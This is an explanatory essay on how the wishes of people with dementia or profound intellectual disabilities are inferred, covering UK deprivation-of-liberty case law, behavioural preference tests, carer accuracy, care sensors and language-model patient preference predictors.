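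Critics worry about people whose expressed wishes put them in danger. In *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* (2015), Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that the committee's position threatened disabled people's rights to health, liberty and even life. A defender could reply that interpreting someone's wishes doesn't require going along with everything she does. If Ruth sets off in her nightdress for a bus that stopped running in 1970, the best interpretation may be that she wants to go home, and somebody can walk with her. This is humane, but it gives the interpreter a lot of power. A relative who would have overruled Ruth for her own good could now do so through an interpretation of what she wants.

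All three standards would require Helen to consider what Ruth has said about cooking, and not just the assistant's entry about toast.

### The Northern Ireland case

Confining someone on her behalf is a grave step. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to liberty, and the European Court of Human Rights finds that a state has deprived someone of it when she is confined to a restricted space for more than a negligible time, she has not validly consented, and the state is responsible. The confinement then needs legal authority, and she has a right to challenge it in court.

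In 2014 the UK Supreme Court interpreted this very broadly in *Cheshire West*. The case concerned two sisters with learning disabilities, called MIG and MEG in court, and a man called P. MIG lived with a foster mother whom she called "Mummy". She had never tried to leave alone and showed no wish to, but her foster mother would have stopped her. The justices held by four to three that even MIG was deprived of her liberty. Under their "acid test", it was enough that a person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. It made no difference that MIG was content, that her home was ordinary or that the arrangements were kind. Baroness Hale wrote, "A gilded cage is still a cage." Everyone in the case assumed that people without capacity couldn't validly consent, so nobody argued the point.

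The ruling gave hundreds of thousands of people a right to independent checks, which the authorities then couldn't carry out. Referrals rose from 13,700 in the year before the ruling to 332,455 in England in 2023–24, when the backlog was 123,790.

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to change the official code of practice so that people without capacity could count as consenting if they expressed positive wishes and feelings about their care. The region's Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether this would be lawful. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2 June 2026), seven justices unanimously answered yes and overruled *Cheshire West*. Courts and care staff must now weigh the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff apply them, the person's own attitude, and how normal the setting is. No single factor is decisive.

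### How much Ruth would have to understand

Suppose Ruth moves to a care home with a keypad on the front door, and an assessor finds that she can't weigh up whether to live there. Under *Cheshire West*, she could not have consented to the confinement. She now can if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic understanding of her living circumstances, can express a view about them and shows that she accepts them. Lord Sales and Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, draw the line at whether a person is aware enough "to register whether they are happy or unhappy" and to protest if unhappy.

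Ruth wouldn't have to understand the alternatives or what legal protection she would lose. The UK Supreme Court justified this low threshold on the ground that whether a place feels like a home or a prison is a basic part of human experience, and someone who is confused about much else may still have a meaningful opinion about it. The justices thought that respect for a person's dignity required taking that opinion seriously. They added that repeated professional assessments can themselves be intrusive, and can leave a contented person feeling that nobody trusts her view of her own home.

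The result sounds contradictory, because Ruth could lack the capacity to consent to living in the home and still validly consent to being confined there. University Hospital Southampton's *Deprivation of liberty safeguards (DoLS)*, an update for clinicians, calls this a "novel species" of consent. The justices distinguish two uses of the word. Someone who consents to waive a right must do so freely, with full information and ordinarily with legal capacity. Valid consent under Article 5 is considered earlier, as part of deciding whether there is any deprivation of liberty to justify.

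The justices reasoned that a man left catatonic by a stroke is not deprived of liberty, because he can't exercise physical liberty and nobody is overriding his will. They also said that when a person can't express any view, a court may in an appropriate case look to the view of whoever has authority to decide in that person's best interests. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), who were barristers on opposing sides of the case, point out in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that no party had suggested this second idea. If later courts adopt it, a surrogate's agreement could remove the safeguards that check what surrogates and carers do.

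### Silence, protest and sedatives

For tacit agreement, the justices relied on *Mihailovs v Latvia*, a Strasbourg case about a man whose wife was his legal guardian. He objected to his first care home and went to court to get out. He later moved to a more open one, said he was satisfied there and resisted a plan to move him again. The Strasbourg judges found a deprivation of liberty in the first home but not in the second, where he had "tacitly agreed to stay". The UK Supreme Court concluded that people can give tacit consent if they understand their situation and don't object despite a realistic opportunity to do so.

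The justices also warned that mere compliance may be weak evidence of consent, and that nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. Northern Ireland's draft code went further by requiring evidence of a positive attitude, such as a resident regularly saying that she likes where she lives or seeming keen to get back after a trip. The people confining her also had to be able to explain at any time why they regarded her as consenting. The justices said that the draft needed revising in the light of their judgment, but this part seems worth keeping. If a resident has given up trying a locked kitchen door, people who look only for objections could mistake her resignation for agreement.

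If Ruth says she wants to go home, or keeps trying the front door, that view deserves the same respect. Her objection will usually mean that she is deprived of her liberty, if the other circumstances also point to detention. She gets an independent assessment and a way to have a judge review her case, though the judge may decide that she should stay despite her objection.

Drugs can stop a person from objecting. In an earlier Strasbourg case, *HL v United Kingdom*, an autistic man never tried to leave the psychiatric hospital where he was an informal patient. Staff had sedated him much of the time and would have detained him formally if he had tried to leave, so the justices agreed that his compliance wasn't consent. They saw MEG's case differently. She took tranquillisers for anxiety, but they didn't seem to stop her forming a view of where she lived. She had outbursts and staff sometimes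 restrained her, but the justices thought she was happy there overall. They concluded that neither sister had been deprived of her liberty, and left P's position open.

Their confidence about the sisters is a little worrying. They relied on the findings of the trial judge, who had described the sisters' wishes as "manifest and clearly expressed" but had not met either of them or visited their homes.

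### Compliance mistaken for contentment

The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had warned the court about this kind of error. They argued that a "positive attitude" was too vague a test, and that the people applying it might have their own reasons for finding one. Some people with learning disabilities or mental health problems agree with whoever is asking. Others hide their distress, or comply because they fear what will happen if they don't. Staff may attribute a protest to someone's condition. When a person's wishes change from week to week, it is hard to say when consent has ended.

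The charities also thought it made no sense to find that a woman couldn't decide about a particular placement and then find that she had consented to it. Their most practical point was that if she is called content, she lives under the same restrictions as before but loses independent representation and access to a court. The Official Solicitor, who represents people without capacity when nobody else can, raised the same concern about access to the courts. She was also uneasy that the justices were deciding the question without the facts of a real person's case.

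The justices answered that difficulty in reading some people's wishes is no reason to disregard everyone's. They added that people in care keep other protections, including best-interests decisions, care reviews and the right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention. The first answer seems right. But listening to Ruth doesn't require taking away her independent check, and the protections that remain depend more on the people already responsible for her care. The justices replied on legal grounds that a wish for more safeguards, however understandable, couldn't change what "deprivation of liberty" means.

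According to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, the charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" and said that closed institutions without outside scrutiny had led to abuse before.

Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, objects that detention can now rest on "an inference by the state that an incapacitous person is content". Once officials infer this, they no longer have to justify the detention, so nothing prompts anyone to check the inference. Wells somewhat understates the court's conditions, since apparent contentment isn't enough if the person lacks basic awareness or there is serious doubt. But the people who decide whether there is serious doubt will often be those running the home.

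The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) tells staff in England to ask how they know what a person understands and wants, not just whether she complies. It lists fear, pressure, sedation and not wanting to be a burden as things that can keep people quiet, and advises staff to refer doubtful cases for a decision. The Northern Ireland Department of Health's *What does deprivation of liberty mean following the UK Supreme Court judgment* warns that "contentment is not the same as consent" and adds learned compliance and a lack of real alternatives to the list. Several of these might apply to Ruth, particularly if she has decided not to worry Helen.

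*Article 8 protections after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a case about twin sisters in which a judge considered what Article 8 still requires once a court has found that someone isn't deprived of her liberty. Kelly and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court's ruling can't be taken to the European Court of Human Rights because it didn't decide any individual's rights, so there is no victim who could apply.

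### From a locked door to a kitchen log

The judgment doesn't establish that Ruth can consent to a motion sensor by seeming content, even if she can consent to a locked door that way. A company might argue that one follows from the other, but the judgment concerns liberty under Article 5, not data collection or what software may infer. The UK Supreme Court mentions electronic monitoring only in passing, in a list of restrictive measures that carers could misuse, along with sedatives and physical restraint.

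To extend the ruling, the company would have to show that Ruth was aware of what it said she accepted. She can tell that a door won't open, and she knows how she feels about that. She can't notice a user model in the same way. If she hums while she makes toast, she may be content with her kitchen, but that contentment isn't an attitude toward a file she has never heard of. The argument is more plausible for a wristband she can see and feel, but only for wearing it, not for the conclusions someone draws from its data.

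The company would also need a reason to think that contentment matters to privacy in the way it matters to liberty. Under Article 5, a person's acceptance helps determine whether they have been deprived of liberty at all. Privacy seems different, because a stranger who reads Ruth's diary intrudes on her even if she is content. If her contentment doesn't prevent the intrusion, the company needs her to waive her right, and to do that she must be informed and, ordinarily, have capacity. The GDPR's conditions for consent create a similar obstacle, and if the company relied on another legal ground, it could not call that consent.

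We would learn as little from Ruth's silence about her user model as from her never opening the settings menu. But the man in the Latvian case had already shown that he would complain about a home he disliked, so his silence about the next one was informative.

Somebody independent would have to check whether Ruth is content, using evidence from outside the system, such as a conversation with her or a week with the device switched off. If the assistant inferred from her steady routine that she doesn't mind being watched, it would be using its observations of her to justify observing her further. A mistake would let it collect more of the data that misled it. Care homes, unlike most makers of kitchen assistants, have inspectors and reviews that might catch a wrong conclusion.

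The court's reasoning extends more easily to dissent. Suppose Ruth, who can no longer explain what the assistant does, puts a tea towel over it every evening. She can dislike the device without understanding what a user model is, and the justices' argument for respecting the views of people with impaired understanding applies to her too. She may only be keeping the dust off, but Helen should find out before she takes the towel away. If Ruth wants the device gone, Helen would need a better reason for keeping it than that it works well.

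## How are wishes read when a person cannot put them into words?

To find out why Ruth covers the assistant with a tea towel, Helen could put a radio next to it. If Ruth covers both, she is probably keeping the dust off. If she covers only the assistant, she may well dislike it. Behaviour analysts, psychologists who study how an action's results affect whether someone repeats it, have spent about forty years developing tests like this for people who can't say what they like.

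Many people who cannot put their wishes into words have profound intellectual disabilities. *Eye-tracking-based experimental paradigm to assess social-emotional abilities in young individuals* describes a group with an estimated IQ below 20 to 25, a developmental age of two years or less and severe physical limitations. They depend on other people for nearly everything, so a wrong guess about what they like can affect most of their day.

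### One item, then two

In 1985 Gary Pace and colleagues published a test of preferences in which a tester offers one item at a time. They tried it with six people who had profound intellectual disabilities, using 16 items such as a mirror, a fan and juice. The tester put an item in front of the person and waited five seconds. If she moved towards it, she got to have it briefly. If she didn't, the tester helped her try it and then offered it again. The researchers presented each item ten times and counted it as a preference if she approached it at least 80 per cent of the time.

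Some people reach for almost everything they are offered, so every item gets nearly the same score. In 1992 Wayne Fisher and colleagues, working with four people, offered items in pairs and let each person have only the one they approached first. Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Paired Stimulus (PS) Preference Assessment Session Description* describes a version of this test, with 6 to 12 items, for trained staff.

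The person first samples each item. The tester then picks a pair at random and holds the two items about two feet from her and two feet apart. If she approaches one within five seconds, she gets it for about 30 seconds and the tester removes the other from view. Reaching for an item, leaning a few inches forward, or looking at the item for three seconds straight counts as an approach. If she does nothing, she samples both again and the tester repeats the offer once. This continues until she has seen every pair, which takes 66 trials with 12 items.

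Suppose a woman who has never spoken likes music best, then a hand massage, then a string of lights, then a silk scarf, but would happily accept any of them.

| Item | Approached when offered alone | Chosen when offered in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 100% | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Hand massage | 100% | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Lights | 100% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Scarf | 100% | 0 of 3 (0%) |

Offering the items in pairs shows her order of preference, which single offers don't, but it makes the scarf look worthless even though she likes it. Pairs could also make a disliked item look liked, since one of the four could come top even if she disliked them all. The protocol reduces this risk by telling staff to include things they believe she likes, and by scoring avoidance, such as pushing an item away, separately from no response. If she takes something and then throws it, that doesn't count as choosing it.

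### Will she act to get it?

Reaching for an item may only show curiosity, so researchers check whether the person will do something to get it. Pace and colleagues gave people an item each time they made a simple movement, and found that items they had often approached generally increased the movement more than items they had seldom approached. Fisher and colleagues let people choose between two actions that earned different items. People did more of the action that earned items they had picked when offered a pair, and less of the action that earned items they had favored only when offered one at a time. The older test, which offered items singly, had therefore produced false positives.

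The same check works for things that can't be laid out on a table, such as social contact. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, used pictures to find out which kinds of social contact two autistic people preferred. They then offered social contact as a reward for tasks of increasing difficulty, and the preferred kinds worked better across the tasks. The study had only two participants, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

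Reading wishes from behaviour often fails with people who can barely move. Spevak (2008) notes that researchers have accepted looking, turning towards an item, smiling and laughing as signs of preference, but that few studies have concentrated on people with minimal movement. In a 1996 study by Ivancic and Bailey, whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Assessment & Research*, the reward had an effect only on people who had approached at least one item in 80 per cent or more of trials, and it had no effect on three people with scores that high. The people with long-standing difficulties in learning from training showed no effect, moved less and responded at a different speed. If a person doesn't press a switch for music, observers can't tell from the test whether they don't care for music or can't press the switch in time.

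Somebody has to agree to these tests, because the tester doesn't just watch but sets a task, hands things over and takes them away again. The Kennedy Krieger protocol requires consent from guardians. It also requires staff to ignore all "problem behaviour", presumably to avoid rewarding it, but a person who bangs the table may be asking them to stop.

### "They're both nice, you choose"

People with dementia take the same tests after a lifetime of learning manners. Lucock, Sharp and Jones (2020), in *Preference for leisure items over edible items in individuals with dementia*, tested seven care-home residents with moderate dementia. Each resident was offered four foods and four leisure items in pairs, and saw every pair twice, for a total of 56 trials. An earlier Spanish study of 14 people had found that people with dementia tended to prefer leisure items, unlike most people with intellectual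 disabilities. Six of the seven residents also preferred leisure items, and when offered a food and a leisure item together, the group chose the leisure item 70 per cent of the time.

The researchers checked the rankings by leaving each resident with her highest-, middle- and lowest-ranked leisure items in turn and timing how long she used them. One resident was too ill for this part. Four of the other six used their top item longest. This moderately supports the rankings, since the residents liked all three items to some degree. One woman had chosen even her lowest-ranked activity in 65 per cent of its trials.

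The residents' comments during the trials were at least as informative. Several told the tester to choose, or to offer the food to others first. Edith, whose favourites were both foods, thought she was taking part in a taste test for market research. Frank passed over tea because he "could have tea any time". A tester who recorded only his choices would have concluded that he didn't much like tea, and a kitchen assistant might then have stopped ordering it.

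Frank also kept choosing a book of maps, though his glasses were missing and he couldn't read it. Anne's favourite was a jigsaw, although at first she couldn't place any pieces. By the end of the study she could finish it by herself, and once she carried on for 25 minutes after the session ended. If someone had judged from her early attempts that she no longer enjoyed jigsaws, they would have taken away her favourite activity.

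Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, adapted the procedure to each of four residents in New Zealand. Dorothy, 96, kept offering the researchers tea and asking what the items cost. She had chosen a drawing pad that they later found unused. After they told her that nobody was selling anything and that she wouldn't offend anyone, she almost never chose drawing. Anna, also 96, had ignored the items and talked to the researchers instead. When they chatted with her for ten minutes before the session, she spent an average of 58 per cent of it with a book that she hadn't touched in the standard sessions. It seems she had ignored the book more because she wanted company than because she disliked reading.

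All four could speak in full sentences and consented to take part, so the study doesn't show how well the changes would work for someone who can't. It is still a useful warning, because a resident who can't speak may be just as polite or lonely but unable to tell the tester.

### Smiles and blank looks

When a person can't choose between items, carers and researchers can watch how she reacts to a single item. They count smiles and frowns, or rate how absorbed she seems. Researchers usually test these measures by checking whether two observers of the same session record the same thing. Bigwood and colleagues' observers agreed closely on signs of happiness, and both recorded more of them in the adapted sessions than in the standard ones. But the observers could agree that Anna smiled without knowing what she was smiling at. The first four sessions were also all standard, so some of the improvement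 may have come from Anna getting to know the researchers.

*Enabling Personalization for Digital Cognitive Stimulation to Support Communication* reports a pilot in which 15 people with dementia watched a programme of pictures and other material tailored to them. Thirteen responded strongly to at least one item, and ten scored above 40 out of 50 on an engagement scale. Family photographs got the best response overall, but six people struggled to recognise their relatives or themselves. One person who had shown few positive responses thanked the team at the end, which a staff member said was highly unusual for them, so the score evidently did not reflect their full response.

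A blank look is particularly hard to interpret because dementia often causes apathy, a loss of drive that can leave someone unresponsive to things she used to love. Leone, Deudon and colleagues (2012), in *Are Dementia Patient's Engagement Using Tailored Stimuli the Same*, describe apathy as the most frequent behavioural disturbance. They had residents of four French nursing homes sort 25 items into work, leisure, family, personal and "not interested", so that they could compare engagement with each kind. Such comparisons help an observer interpret a blank look. If a resident ignores her knitting and everything else too, she probably isn't showing a dislike of knitting in particular.

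### Asking the carer instead

Researchers can test how well a relative or nurse who has known someone for years understands that person's wishes by asking both of them the same questions. People with cognitive impairment can answer such questions for longer than many people assume. In 2001 Lynn Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch interviewed 51 people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment and found that they answered consistently about their preferences in daily life. Allison Reamy and colleagues (2011) compared the answers of 266 people with dementia with those of the relatives who cared for them. On average, the relatives rated the person's values as less important than the person did. Carers also tend to rate the quality of life of someone with dementia lower than that person does.

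A carer's reading of a person's wishes can be checked against her own answers only while she can still give them, and carers matter most once she can't. Choice tests can partly replace those answers. Carolyn Green and colleagues found in 1988 that staff opinions about what people with profound disabilities liked did not match the results of systematic testing. When the two disagreed, the things staff had picked didn't work as rewards.

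Carers are more useful for deciding what to offer. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1996), in *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification*, interviewed carers to list items for each person, then let the person choose. This still depends on someone thinking of the right item. One of Dorothy's favourites was a puzzle that neither she nor her carers had mentioned.

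Better questions may also delay the need to guess what a person wants. Burshnic-Neal, Knollman-Porter and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Face Validity of Visual Stimuli Used in Preference Assessments*, studied photographs meant to help older people with communication impairments follow a standard set of questions about life in a nursing home. They asked older people whether each photograph seemed to show what it was supposed to, and how to improve it.

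### Pain scores from a phone

PainChek, an Australian phone app, partly automates this kind of observation. It films a person's face for a few seconds and checks for nine small movements linked with pain, such as a lowered brow. A carer then answers questions about the person's voice, movement and behaviour, and the app combines the results into a pain score. Mustafa Atee and colleagues tested an early version in 2017 on 40 care-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Over 353 paired assessments, its scores correlated at 0.88 with those on the Abbey Pain Scale, a checklist that nurses fill in by watching the resident.

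The two scores agree closely, but both come from observing the same person at about the same time, and neither includes her own account. The camera also supplies only 9 of the app's 42 items, so most of the score depends on a human observer. Babak Taati and colleagues (2019) found that face-tracking software located facial features less accurately in older people with dementia than in healthy older people, which is a serious fault in a tool for reading their faces.

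Emotion is harder still to read, because there is no agreed sign to look for. In a large review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) found that people often don't make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and often make that face when they don't feel it. Angry people scowl less than a third of the time. In *Ethical Robot Design Considerations for Individuals Suffering from a Neurodegenerative Disease*, Sylvester, Temesgen and colleagues recommend building emotion recognition into assistive devices for people with dementia. They say that it can detect anger, happiness and surprise, but they don't test this on anyone with dementia.

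Detecting pain can still do much to explain behaviour. In a Norwegian trial that Bettina Husebo and colleagues published in 2011, 352 nursing-home residents with dementia and disturbed behaviour received either usual care or a stepwise programme of pain relief. After eight weeks, agitation was about 17 per cent lower with pain relief. Pain had apparently caused some of what staff took for temper or wandering, and studying the residents' preferences would not have explained it.

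### What sensors and robots can support

There is fair evidence that some of the changes in routine that home sensors detect are medically meaningful. Over three years, Hiroko Dodge and colleagues (2012) used home sensors to measure the walking speed of 93 older people living alone. Speeds that were slow or varied in unusual ways were linked with mild cognitive impairment.

There is much less evidence for claims about preferences. A bed mat can detect that a man has got up, but not whether he wanted the lavatory or a drink, or was looking for his late wife. To show that they can infer what he wants from a log, researchers would have to compare their inferences with what he picks when someone offers him a choice, as Lucock and colleagues did with their rankings and a stopwatch.

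Robots can record more, including speech and facial expressions, and they can offer things as well as watch. The best evidence concerns whether people respond to them. In a study of 415 care-home residents with dementia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) gave some residents a robotic seal called PARO and others the same seal with its robotic features switched off. Residents talked to and looked at the working seal more. This comparison is a sensible way to isolate what people are responding to, but human raters interpreted the residents' behaviour from video, and the seal itself didn't work out what anybody wanted.

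*The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, describes a pilot with a more talkative robot, a humanoid called Sava meant to support people with mild cognitive impairment. Eleven older people and nine family carers met it. Nearly all those interviewed thought it could be valuable company for lonely people, and many worried that it would talk down to them. These opinions, formed after meeting the robot, are not evidence that it can read people's wishes.

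Another approach is to let people choose the values a device should follow. Buhr, Welsch and Shaukat drew several typical profiles from interviews with 27 people, some with dementia and some their family carers. A user could pick the closest profile, and the monitoring system would use it to weigh its actions. So far they have tested the profiles only in a computer simulation. An advantage of this approach is that it starts from what people said, but someone who can no longer pick a profile would need somebody else to do it.

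### Getting out at the foot of the bed

*Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) analyses interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. The interviewers asked participants about the care they received or gave, then showed them pictures of alarm buttons, wearable devices, room sensors and cameras, and asked about benefits, drawbacks and ethical worries.

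Older people disagreed with one another about monitoring, and so did carers. A woman in her nineties who lived alone accepted that she might fall, and a nursing-home resident was known for never ringing her bell. Others wanted an alarm for the emergencies these two were prepared to risk. Some carers found monitoring a great relief at night. One carer asked of a resident, "Does the senior citizen want this monitoring? What does she get out of it?" Tian and colleagues argue that the equipment disappoints people when carer and resident want different things from it. They recommend that the two discuss their differences openly, as long as care never falls below an adequate minimum.

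The interviewees reacted mostly to pictures, and the researchers didn't interview carers and residents in pairs, so the study can't show how often the two disagree about a particular device. Clara Berridge and Terrie Wetle (2020) did compare older parents with their own adult children. The children were keener than their parents on tracking, sensors and cameras, and they underestimated both how well their parents understood the devices and how much they wanted a say, as Helen might too.

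One carer in the Swiss study described residents who didn't want a pressure mat beside the bed and avoided it by getting out at the foot, with "very acrobatic" manoeuvres. This was a clear refusal, but the mat couldn't record it, because its log is the same when a resident avoids it as when they stay in bed.

Some of the professionals whom Wangmo and colleagues interviewed proposed watching deliberately for such refusals. If a person with advanced dementia seemed agitated or uncomfortable while using a device, they would treat this as withdrawing earlier consent. This is a good principle, at least when a nurse is already in the room.

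### Ruth at the garden door

Suppose that some years from now Ruth lives in a care home and rarely speaks. At six every evening she gets up and walks to the garden door, and the door sensor records this accurately. She may be restless, or sitting may hurt. She may be going out of habit, because she used to take a walk at that hour, or she may want to be outside.

Pain is the first thing to check, because it is urgent and a nurse can look for it the same day. If Ruth winces as she stands or guards one hip, a doctor can try treating the pain and see whether her walks change.

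A coat and a cardigan are enough to test the other explanations. A care worker whom Ruth knows first takes her into the garden in the coat and along the corridor in the cardigan, once each, so that she has tried both. Then, at three and at six o'clock for four days, the care worker holds up one in each hand, swapping hands each time. If Ruth chooses the coat, they walk in the garden, and if she chooses the cardigan, they walk along the corridor.

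| Explanation | Offer at six | Offer at three |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to go out | Takes the coat | Takes the coat |
| Habit | Takes the coat | Stays in her chair |
| Restlessness | Takes either, and settles once she is moving | The same, if she is restless then |
| Pain the nurse missed | Takes either or neither, and stays unsettled | Much the same |

If Ruth had no preference and always took one or the other, the chance of her picking the coat at least seven times out of eight would be only about 3.5 per cent. The care worker goes with her in both cases, so a liking for company can't explain a preference for the coat. It could explain why she takes either, which an evening spent sitting together would help to check. If the result is mixed, Ruth may be taking the cardigan at six because she has already been out at three, much as Frank passed over his tea. If she responds only at six, she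 may have a habit that she also enjoys, or like the garden best at dusk.

She may refuse the test. If she pushes the coat away, the care worker should record that she avoided the coat at that moment, not that she prefers to stay in. The coat may be scratchy, or she may not want this person's help. If she does nothing, the care worker should record a missing answer and not count it either way. Under the Kennedy Krieger protocol, the tester would offer the pair again within seconds, but here there is no hurry, and repeated offers could wear her down until she takes something just to please the care worker.

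Bigwood and colleagues asked for agreement at the start of every session, and asked carers beforehand how each person showed distress so they would know when to stop. Ruth's care worker could do the same with Helen's help. If Ruth turns away or shows distress, the test ends for the day, because her dissent counts even if she can't explain it. Someone else might try once more later in the week, without the coat. If she refuses again, the staff should drop the test and keep walking with her at six.

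## Should a patient's past decide what is done for them now?

A care worker can hold up a coat to find out whether Ruth wants to go into the garden, but can't find out that way whether she would want a ventilator. Suppose Ruth gets pneumonia in the care home, and the doctor asks Helen whether her mother would have wanted intensive care or comfort care in the home. Ruth can no longer say, so most of the evidence is what she said, wrote and chose before her dementia became severe.

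Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that substituted judgment combines two claims. The first is about what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she still had capacity, and the second is that her carers ought to follow that decision. Software might help Helen with the first, but it couldn't establish the second, however accurate it was.

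### Predicting from people like her

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model of what incapacitated patients would choose. Researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health and attitudes, and about which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses. They would then work out which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, her doctor could enter her details and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

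Suppose 700 of 1,000 surveyed women who resemble Ruth would refuse a ventilator in her situation. The model would then give a 70 per cent chance that she would refuse it too. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for such a prediction. Helen and the doctor could simply discuss it. They could follow it unless Helen objected. Or they could follow it unless there were compelling reasons to think it contradicted Ruth's values, which Helen would have to provide.

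### Predicting from her own words

Critics objected that Ruth might not want what a thousand other women wanted. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised version, called P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). It would use material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. She could also answer questionnaires while she still had capacity, or play a game that made her choose between, say, a longer life and a more comfortable one. If there wasn't enough of this material, relatives could answer questions about her.

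Developers would start with a language model trained on general text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on the patient's material so that its output reflects her. They could give some sources more weight by repeating them more often in training. For example, they might train the model on Ruth's answers to a medical questionnaire many times and on her shopping history only once. That seems wise, since her shopping history would include bread that the kitchen assistant ordered without being told to.

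The finished model would estimate which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how strongly she would feel about it. It would also estimate how she would want others to decide, including how much say her family should have. Helen and the doctors would treat these estimates as one piece of evidence and remain responsible for the decision.

### How often relatives get it right

Researchers usually test relatives by asking about imagined illnesses and comparing each relative's prediction with what the patient says she would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, put relatives' accuracy at 68 per cent. It covered 2,595 pairs of people and 151 scenarios, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* More than nine in ten of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient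 alive.

Choosing a relative carefully doesn't seem to make predictions of a patient's wishes much more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review that found that relatives whom patients had picked were no more accurate than those the law assigned, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make relatives less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a study in which relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. Across the studies it lists, accuracy ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71.

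A relative can also score highly while knowing little about what the patient wants. In a study of imagined strokes, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Their relatives predicted the patients' answers correctly 96 per cent of the time. A stranger who guessed that every patient would want the drug would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

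Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

As it happens, 195 of the relatives also said yes. If the two groups had answered independently, they would have agreed in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1 per cent of cases. This gives:

κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

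A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The relatives knew that nearly everyone wants treatment for a stroke, but they were poor at spotting the few who don't.

### The Swiss prototype

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke and colleagues describe the first working predictor based on machine learning, which they built. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans and tried to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more about the person's own preferences.

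The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent. All three models did better than the participants' own partners. This is the most impressive result, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers.

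*Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* reports that 65.2 per cent of respondents to the same Swiss survey wanted CPR. If the share was similar in Starke's sample, a program that always answered yes would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. The best model, at 70.6 per cent, would then have added only 5 or 6 percentage points.

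Only 9.3 per cent of those respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to survive CPR outside hospital, and those who overestimated the odds were more likely to want it. So even a perfect predictor of what people say about CPR would reproduce choices that some of them might change if they knew the real odds.

Earp and colleagues say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that a predictor should avoid reproducing a patient's mistakes. It should look for the treatment that fits her deeper values, even if she would have refused it out of a terror of needles. That is a reasonable aim, but somebody has to decide which of her refusals came from fear and which from conviction. Her past behaviour can't show which, for the same reason that sensor data can't show whether Ruth's walk at two in the morning was a mistake.

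### Eighty-five per cent of what?

By April 2026 Earp and colleagues had not finished their own prototype. They are hopeful partly because of a 2024 study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The answers scored about 85 per cent. Earp and colleagues say that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most relatives achieve.

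The researchers calculated the 85 per cent figure by dividing the model's accuracy by each person's consistency, because people don't always repeat their own answers two weeks later. It is therefore not the share of answers the model got right. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives Park's figure as 86 per cent and adds that such scores don't establish how much less researchers could safely ask people.

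*Twin-2K-500* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for a similar set of models. The models got 71.7 per cent of answers right, which was 87.7 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked twice. Dividing the first figure by the second puts that rate at about 82 per cent. If Park's participants were equally consistent, Park's 85 per cent would mean about 70 per cent of answers right, close to the 68 per cent that relatives achieve. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it removes most of the models' apparent advantage.

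Tests closer to medicine give mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used answers from real cancer patients to generate 50 artificial patients, each with 48 choices between two treatments. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may need fewer examples.

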